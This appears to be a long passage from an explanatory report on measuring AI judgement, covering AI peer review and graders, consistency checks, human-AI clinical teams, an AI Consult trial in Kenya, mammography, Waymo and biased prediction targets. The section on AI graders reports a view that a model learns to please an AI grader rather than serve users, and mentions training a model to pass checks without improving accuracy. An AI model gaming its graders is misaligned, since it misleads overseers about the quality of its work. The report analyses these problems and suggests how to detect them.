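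The editors' judgements make it unlikely that only other AI systems like AI reviews, although ten pairs are too few to estimate how often editors in general would agree. But a review should improve the paper and help a journal decide whether to publish it, and a preferred review may do neither. A stronger test would insert known errors into manuscripts and count how many each reviewer found. Another would randomly assign each author one kind of review and compare the revised papers.

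The study did find that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews, which is closer to a measure of accuracy. But the newsletter Scalene summarizes a study in which AI reviewers made more factual errors than people. The AI reviewers still scored better overall because their correct points were more significant and better supported. The results may differ because the studies used different models or counted different things as errors.

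In the study that Scalene describes, different AI reviewers repeated each other's points far more than human reviewers did. A journal that replaced three people with three AI systems could therefore get a narrower range of criticisms. Comparing reviews in pairs wouldn't reveal this loss, because an editor could still prefer every AI review to every human one.

### AI systems as graders

An AI grader can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but its preferences may have little to do with quality. On *TASTE*, reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred answer by up to 25 percentage points. King and Worthington guarded against this by testing both orders. Using a grader from another company prevents a model from grading its own developer's work, but models from different companies can still favour the same style of writing.

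Inc. Russia reports that in a study by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, GPT-6 Astra judged 135 papers that nine AI systems, including itself, had written about 15 open scientific problems. Its own papers came first in one version of the ranking. Scientists agreed with all of its verdicts on the direction of the research, but with only about two-thirds of its verdicts on scientific quality. Scientists may agree with one another no more often than that, given the disagreements in *TASTE*. GPT-6 Astra's papers may also deserve first place, but the ranking would be more convincing with a different judge.

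thezvi thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, and that this might not match what the user wants. If so, rising scores from AI graders could reflect better work or just a better understanding of the graders. Human experts can look for the difference by regrading a random sample. If their scores stay flat while the AI grader's scores rise, the model is probably learning to please the grader.

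### Finding mistakes through contradictions

A consistency check needs neither expert opinions nor outcomes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define one using two conditions, *P* and *Q*. *P* is a relation between questions, and *Q* is a relation that must then hold between their right answers. A system *f* passes the check if its own answers also satisfy *Q* whenever the questions satisfy *P*:

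*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

In their example, *x*₁ is the question of how likely Argentina is to win the 2026 World Cup, and *x*₂ is the question of how likely it is to get through the group stage. *P* holds because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage. *Q* is the condition that the first probability can't be higher than the second.

Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one answer must be wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. We can't tell which, but we can work out a minimum for the total error. If the true probabilities are *w* for winning and *g* for getting through the group stage, the total error is at least:

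(0.5 − *w*) + (*g* − 0.4) = 0.1 + (*g* − *w*)

Since *g* is at least as large as *w*, the two errors add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one of the answers is off by 5 points or more.

This method can find mistakes even when a system is much better than the people checking it. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board should leave the rating unchanged. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.25, an eighth of the scale.

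These positions were artificial. On 400,000 positions from a database of real games, swapping the two sides changed the rating by more than 0.25 only about 0.01% of the time. But in one position from a master-level game, Leela made a serious mistake that a beginner could recognize as a contradiction. It gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put Black's chance at 0% once that move was played.

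Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When the researchers used a program to look for contradictions instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many. A low failure rate on random cases is therefore not very reassuring if somebody has a reason to look for failures.

Language models did much worse in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast sporting records that did not improve steadily from year to year. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. In later tests, *OptimismBench* reported few violations of the kind of rule in the World Cup example, and Potash found that larger inconsistencies went with larger errors.

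Passing a consistency check proves very little by itself. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all of these tests, and a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would pass the World Cup test. A developer could also train a model to pass particular checks without making its answers more accurate.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some decisions eventually produce results, but luck affects those results. Suppose the better of two projects has a 60% chance of success and the worse one 40%. If a lab runs both and exactly one succeeds, it will be the better project about 69% of the time (0.36 ÷ 0.52). Someone who always picked the better project would seem wrong in almost a third of these cases.

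This limit resembles the one that expert disagreement creates, but luck doesn't bias scores towards people who think like the experts. Over enough cases, a system that chooses better than the experts will score higher.

That advantage disappears if the outcome depends on experts' opinions. In 2025, *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggested that citations might be a flawed proxy for good research. A paper can attract citations because its authors are famous or because other people want to correct it.

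*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields later published. The AI proposals fell well short of matching those papers. This method could penalize a model for a good idea that nobody else had. But experts who didn't know the source of each proposal gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak. The experts might still have undervalued a few good but unusual ones.

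*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) shortens the wait for outcomes by using choices that AI agents faced partway through long tasks. The model under test has to pick the better direction before it sees the recorded outcome. The paper notes that judgements of ideas often reverse after somebody carries them out, which is a reason to doubt preferences based only on written proposals, including those in *TASTE*.

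### When the system is better than its checkers

Suppose a lab's AI system really does choose projects better than the lab's own researchers. The table shows what each check would reveal.

| Check | What the lab would see | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with researchers | A score that may fall as the system improves | Mistakes that the system and the researchers share |
| Preference between answers | A high score, if researchers can recognize better choices than their own | Faults that are hard to notice in a well-written answer |
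| Consistency | Some definite mistakes, but no proof that the system is better | Answers that are wrong in a consistent way |
| Measured outcomes | A higher average score than the researchers' | Anything the measurement leaves out |

Measured outcomes are the best evidence, but running every project is expensive. The lab can run only the pairs on which the system and the researchers disagree, because McNemar's test uses only those pairs. If they disagree on 23 of 100 pairs and the system's choice does better in 17 of them, the lab has fairly good evidence that the system is better (p = 0.03). With outcomes as noisy as those in the 60% and 40% example, even a system that was always right would win only about 16 of 23 decided pairs on average, so the lab would need to test more disagreements.

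## Do people and AI systems decide better together?

On average, people decide better with an AI system's help than without it, but together they do worse than the better of the two would alone. When the AI is better than the person, adding the person often lowers accuracy.

### When a combination can win

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a physician in 80, and their errors are independent. On average, the cases divide like this:

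| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

A physician who always knew when to override the AI would miss only the two cases that both got wrong, and would score 98%. A physician who overrode the AI at random in a fifth of cases would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88% on average, which is worse than the AI alone.

People and AI systems can decide better together only if they make mistakes on different cases, as with any second opinion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and AI judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

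The physician and the AI must also know whose judgement to follow when they disagree. They disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them. If the physician overrode the AI in ten of the 26, the score would rise from 90% to 92% if the physician was right in six of those ten, but fall to 88% if the physician was right in only four.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, formally set out when a person and an AI together decide better than either alone. If the person keeps every answer on which both agree, the combination beats the AI only when the person's overrides fix more errors than they cause. It beats the person only when the AI's advice fixes more of the person's errors than it causes. In clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which an AI much more accurate than the people using it can discourage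 them from correcting it.

### Trials on written cases

Three trials compared clinicians using their normal resources, clinicians who also had an AI system, and the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided what to do next for patients in five cases. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 clinicians diagnosed 302 difficult published cases, half of the time with help from Google's AMIE.

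| Task and AI system | Score | Clinicians | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | Median share of points for reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 | Average share of points for the plan | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, AMIE | Lists of up to ten diseases that include the right one | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

GPT-4's 92% in the first trial is a points score, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Physicians and GPT-4 earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so a physician who thought of the right disease but wrote little about it would lose points.

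More surprisingly, physicians with access to GPT-4 gained only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own. More than a quarter of the physicians had used a language model once or never. Others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

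In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored clearly higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The scoring favoured long answers, as it did in a later study of OpenAI's o1 on the same cases. Adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's benefit to physicians from 6.5 points to 3.7. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), explains that the low scores are not failing grades, because the rubric gave points for every reasonable answer that a panel of experts could think of. Even with GPT-4's help, physicians scored far below the 89% that o1 later achieved alone.

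In the AMIE trial, the benefit to clinicians depends on how many of the diseases on their list are counted. When only the first disease counted, clinicians were right 25.2% of the time with AMIE and 24.3% with search engines and other references. AMIE alone was right 29.2% of the time. AMIE therefore mostly helped clinicians include the right disease further down the list, which is useful if they go on to test for it.

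### What hundreds of experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. They tended to fall short of that better performer when making decisions and to beat it when creating content. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the problem was going away.

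*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer and much larger analysis, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But they still fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

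The shortfall is less certain than the benefit, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The better of the two is also a slightly unfair standard, because the higher score is often partly luck. The agents may also have made errors that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Combinations did better when people and AI systems handled different parts of a task, though this comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. People also benefited more when the AI explained its answers, but explanations may help only people who can learn when to trust them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that explanations were associated with a gain over the better of the person or the AI alone when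 participants also found out whether decisions had been right, and with a loss when they didn't.

### How radiologists weigh AI advice

To combine their own judgement with an AI's, people need to know how much the AI's answer adds to what they have already seen. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

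The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, although it saw only the X-ray. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The estimates improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did make the estimates more accurate, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

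Agarwal and colleagues found that this formula described the radiologists' estimates best:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. Somebody who weighs independent evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

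Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. If the AI has detected something new, the estimate should rise to 50%. If it has only detected a shadow the radiologist already took into account, the estimate should stay at 20%. The formula gives about 30% either way, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. People can therefore give an AI too little weight in general and still be misled when it repeats evidence they have already considered.

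The AI in this experiment dates from 2019. A newer system that also read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for generative AI.

### Do experts know something the algorithm doesn't?

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to detect this:

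1. Find pairs of patients who look identical to the algorithm.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the physicians' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count the wrong decisions after the swaps.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the results with the number of wrong decisions the physicians really made.

If the physicians know nothing useful beyond the algorithm's data, swapping their decisions should reduce errors about as often as it adds them. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of the swapped versions, the physicians must be using information that the algorithm doesn't have.

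Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for facts such as blood pressure. Physicians' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would also have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the physicians.

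Yet the physicians could tell apart patients whom the score treated as identical. Among 1,000 pairs of such patients, swapping the physicians' decisions between the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. In the other 956, it would have made no difference, for instance because the physicians had admitted both patients. The physicians may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but don't count towards the score.

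The test shows that physicians have useful information the algorithm lacks, but not how to combine the two. An AI system that reads the physician's notes might already have that information. Few patients would have identical data in such a system, so researchers could instead pair patients with the same predicted risk. The test would then show whether physicians add anything to the system's predictions.

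### Ways to divide the work

One option is to ask people for their opinion before showing them the AI's. McDuff and colleagues did this so they could see how advice changed each answer. With AMIE's help, clinicians added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a study of creative work. Feedback from a language model on people's own drafts helped non-experts, but having the model write the main draft hurt experts, who stayed too close to its version. Giving an opinion first doesn't ensure that people weigh the advice well, though.

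Another option is to split cases by the AI's confidence, so that nobody has to weigh advice. Suppose the AI from the first example is confident in 70 cases and gets 68 of them right, but gets only 22 of the other 30 right, for a total of 90. If the physician decides those 30 alone and gets 80% right, the total is 68 + 24 = 92. If the physician also finds them hard and gets only 70% right, the total is 89, which is worse than letting the AI decide every case.

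Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best way to split the radiologists' cases would be to leave most to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. If missing a condition were very harmful, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases. If radiologists weighed the AI's advice correctly, it would be worth showing them the advice much more often.

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI recommends a decision and a person may overrule it. Most of the bail judges who had this power did worse than the risk score they overruled. Grove and Meehl suggested strict limits on overriding formulas, and a hospital could apply similar limits to AI by asking physicians to overrule it only when they can name a fact it didn't have.

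A veto can also work in one direction only, as when either the physician or the AI can order a test and neither can block one. If each has a sensitivity and specificity equal to its accuracy in the first example, sensitivity rises from the AI's 90% to 98%, but specificity falls from 90% to 72%. When one patient in ten is sick, this arrangement is better than the AI alone only if a missed case is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

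### Over-reliance, lost skill and accountability

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when one's own was right. In the first example, a physician who accepted every AI answer would still score 90%, ten points more than without the AI. But nobody would notice if the AI became less accurate, perhaps because the hospital began to see a different kind of patient.

Loss of skill could make this worse, because a physician who rarely diagnoses anyone unaided may become less able to recognize the AI's mistakes. The trials on written cases are too short to measure this. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, for example, used GPT-4 for an hour at most. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their averages don't show what happens to learning or skill over time. A hospital could check for loss of skill by regularly testing its physicians on cases without the AI. Splitting cases by confidence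 would also leave trainees with fewer of the easy cases that they learn from.

The usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that patients need someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. But a physician who approves every recommendation is not checking the system's decisions, and may be blamed for errors that no one could reasonably have caught. Someone can also be accountable for an AI system without deciding every case, by choosing when to use it, reviewing samples of its decisions and stopping it when it fails. A hospital that requires approval of each case should count how many errors the approvals prevent and how many they introduce.

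### Should tests score the team?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI evaluations should score people and AI systems working together. Developers improve what tests measure, so testing AI alone encourages them to build systems that replace people. Such tests also tend to reward confident answers over useful habits such as asking questions or admitting uncertainty. A more accurate AI can lead to worse joint decisions if people find it harder to predict when it will be wrong.

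Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose testing every system alone, using simulated users to compare designs, and saving tests with real people mainly for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably show less bias and fatigue than real people.

A hospital planning to give physicians an AI adviser needs the score of physicians and AI working together, but that score can be misleading by itself. If Goh and colleagues had compared only the assisted and unassisted physicians, they would have missed that GPT-4 alone scored much higher. Researchers should therefore report scores for the people, the AI and the two together whenever the AI could do the task by itself.

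## Do more accurate decisions lead to better outcomes?

More accurate decisions sometimes lead to better outcomes, but the benefit can be lost at several stages between the decision and the result. In a Kenyan trial with more than 9,000 patients, an AI system appeared to improve clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans but had no clear effect on how patients fared. Waymo's driverless cars, by contrast, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

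### From good advice to healthier patients

When a four-month-old boy came to a Nairobi clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose, the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. AI Consult, a system that checks clinicians' notes as they type, advised her to examine his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). For the boy to benefit, the advice had to be right, Njeri had to follow it, his care had to change as a result, and the new care had to work.

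*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of AI Consult, which measured each of these steps. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the system, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. AI Consult used GPT-4o and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found.

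| Step | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 1,000 red alerts, reviewed by experts | 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate |
| Uptake | What clinicians did about those alerts | 19.5% fully followed, 57.3% partly, 23.2% not at all |
| Better decisions | Notes from 2,000 visits, rated by experts | Odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high for diagnoses and 1.71 times for treatment plans |
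| Better outcomes | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with AI Consult, 2.0% without |

Treatment failure meant coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

The experts thought clinicians responded wrongly to 71.6% of the red alerts. Since nearly all the alerts were appropriate, most of these mistakes must have been failures to follow good advice fully.

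The improvement at the third step was large. Odds 1.74 times as high mean that if half of the diagnoses made without AI Consult reached a given rating, about 64% of those made with it would. But the experts rated notes, and clinicians could copy the system's suggestions straight into them. The treatments that Agweyu and colleagues checked separately changed much less. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had AI Consult and to 79% when they didn't, and there was no detectable difference in how often they started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

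The Nigerian study *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* gives a further reason not to rely on notes. After reading a language model's comments, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed little benefit. The model's advice led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

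The health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that would have brought their plans closer to the physicians', so giving them the final decision did little to filter out bad advice.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). News of the trial could leave opposite impressions, because University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in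 failures. Both explain that the difference was not statistically significant.

The reversal probably happened because the researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients, which left the two groups unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the group that sees more of them will have more failures, however good its decisions are.

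An invented example with two clinics shows how this can hide a benefit:

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 48 of 1,200 (4%) | 72 of 2,400 (3%) |
| Healthier patients | 28 of 2,800 (1%) | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) |
| Both | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but its overall failure rate is higher because most of its patients are at the clinic that treats sicker people.

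Adjusting for the clinician could also have contributed, because it stops a few clinicians with unusually many failures from dominating the result. Agweyu and colleagues don't give the number of failures at each clinic, so neither explanation is certain. They estimate that AI Consult reduced failures at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

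The adjusted result is more reliable because it accounts for imbalances between the groups, but its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more.

### How many patients would settle it?

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

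*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives about 10,800 patients per group. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The same adjustment here gives about 16,200 per group, compared with about 4,700 in the trial.

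The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, and its results make a benefit that large unlikely. A smaller fall, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would still be worth having, since it would spare one patient in 200 a failure at a cost of about four cents per patient. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths alone would take more than 100,000 patients, because these events were rare, with only 31 in the whole comparison.

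There are also reasons to expect a small effect. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham announcement that many people who visit a clinic have an illness that will clear up whatever the clinician does. Two weeks is too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure, or perhaps of finding a baby's heart defect.

The comparison group may also have been unusually good. The clinics had used an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, so some of the clinicians who worked without it during the trial had probably already learned from it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such learning, with the share of visits in which clinicians' first drafts set off a red alert falling from 45% to 35% during the study.

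That study covered 39,849 visits at the same chain of clinics, and its results looked much better. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for the clinics or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. But the physicians who counted the errors were independent, and the later trial also found better notes, so there is little reason to doubt the result.

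The two studies mostly agree once we compare the same steps. Both found better records, but neither established that patients were healthier. Korom and colleagues judged errors from the notes. When they asked patients by telephone, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Patients in the trial's AI Consult group each spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while running the model cost four cents per patient. This saving may matter to a clinic even without a health benefit. However, the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the four cents doesn't include the cost of building and maintaining the system.

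### Breast cancer screening

A large enough trial can count more serious outcomes. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other group, an AI system decided whether each X-ray needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarizes earlier results in which AI-supported mammography screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. It was harder to determine whether the AI would also reduce interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

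Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided in advance to count the AI as no worse if it could not plausibly increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it met that standard. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that the AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval doesn't support this because it also allows an increase of up to 18%.

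The AI group had higher sensitivity (80.5% compared with 73.8%) and the same specificity (98.5%). Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, so we can calculate from these figures that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. There were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, so most of the 1.4 additional cancers found probably would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years.

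Some of these cancers may have been growing slowly, and finding them early could save lives, but others might never have caused any trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Sensitivity counts both kinds as successes, so it doesn't measure how much the extra detection helped. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 compared with 89), which is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance. The saving in radiologists' time is much better established.

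### Driverless cars

Unlike AI Consult, which can only advise, Waymo's software drives the car, so nobody can ignore its decisions, and a bad one can cause a crash within seconds. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured somebody (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

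*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion from older data, covering about 50 million miles of driving up to the end of 2024. Waymo has to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report them, so the researchers read descriptions of the crashes and counted only those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but this was based on just two crashes.

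The two studies find similar reductions in injury crashes, although they use very different human crash rates. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes, 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.28 in the independent study. Even if we compare the higher rate for Waymo's cars with the lower rate for people, the cars have 55% fewer injury crashes.

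Part of the difference arises because nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the gap, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82% in Waymo's data, and airbags go off in empty cars too. The human rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so they are suitable for estimating the effect on road safety but not for judging whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Neither study covers freeways, and Waymo doesn't think it has driven far enough to compare deaths. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of the institute behind the independent study calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

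Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator began examining whether 2,895 Waymo vehicles still pass stopped school buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, though Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued a recall over closed lanes. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from cars driving in closed lanes, so a count of crashes would not have revealed the fault.

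### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A system can also predict accurately but make bad decisions when it predicts something other than what its users care about. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

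*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

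If the programme had enrolled people by their health instead of their predicted costs, the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients. When the researchers and the algorithm's maker changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

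Cost would have been a reasonable target if the hospitals had only wanted to save money. Even without knowing how the algorithm worked, they could have found the problem by checking whether people with the same score were equally ill.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Acting on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 200 people with advanced cancer. Of the 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 are alive a year later, and of the 100 with slow-growing tumours, 60 are. A model learns these rates, and the hospital stops treating anyone whose predicted chance of surviving the year is below 50%. But radiotherapy had been helping the people with fast-growing tumours, and without it only ten of the next 100 such patients survive the year.

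Thirty more people have died, but the model now seems better. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.77 because a larger share of the survivors are people it rated highly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically when this can happen. The model's predictions were accurate for treated patients, but the hospital wrongly treated a low chance of survival as evidence that radiotherapy wouldn't help.

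Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, since the model predicted that 40% of people with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 10% did. But the hospital might conclude that the model's original predictions had been too high, and retrain it to predict 10%. The retrained model would be well calibrated, but it would make withholding treatment look even more sensible.

Good calibration doesn't show that a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. If using the model saved lives, fewer patients would die than it predicted, so it would no longer be well calibrated. To find out whether a model helps, the hospital needs to compare patients treated with and without it, preferably assigned at random, as in the Kenyan trial.

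### When everyone uses the same system

A system can improve one organisation's decisions and still make the overall result worse if many organisations use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen in a model of firms that hire from the same applicants.

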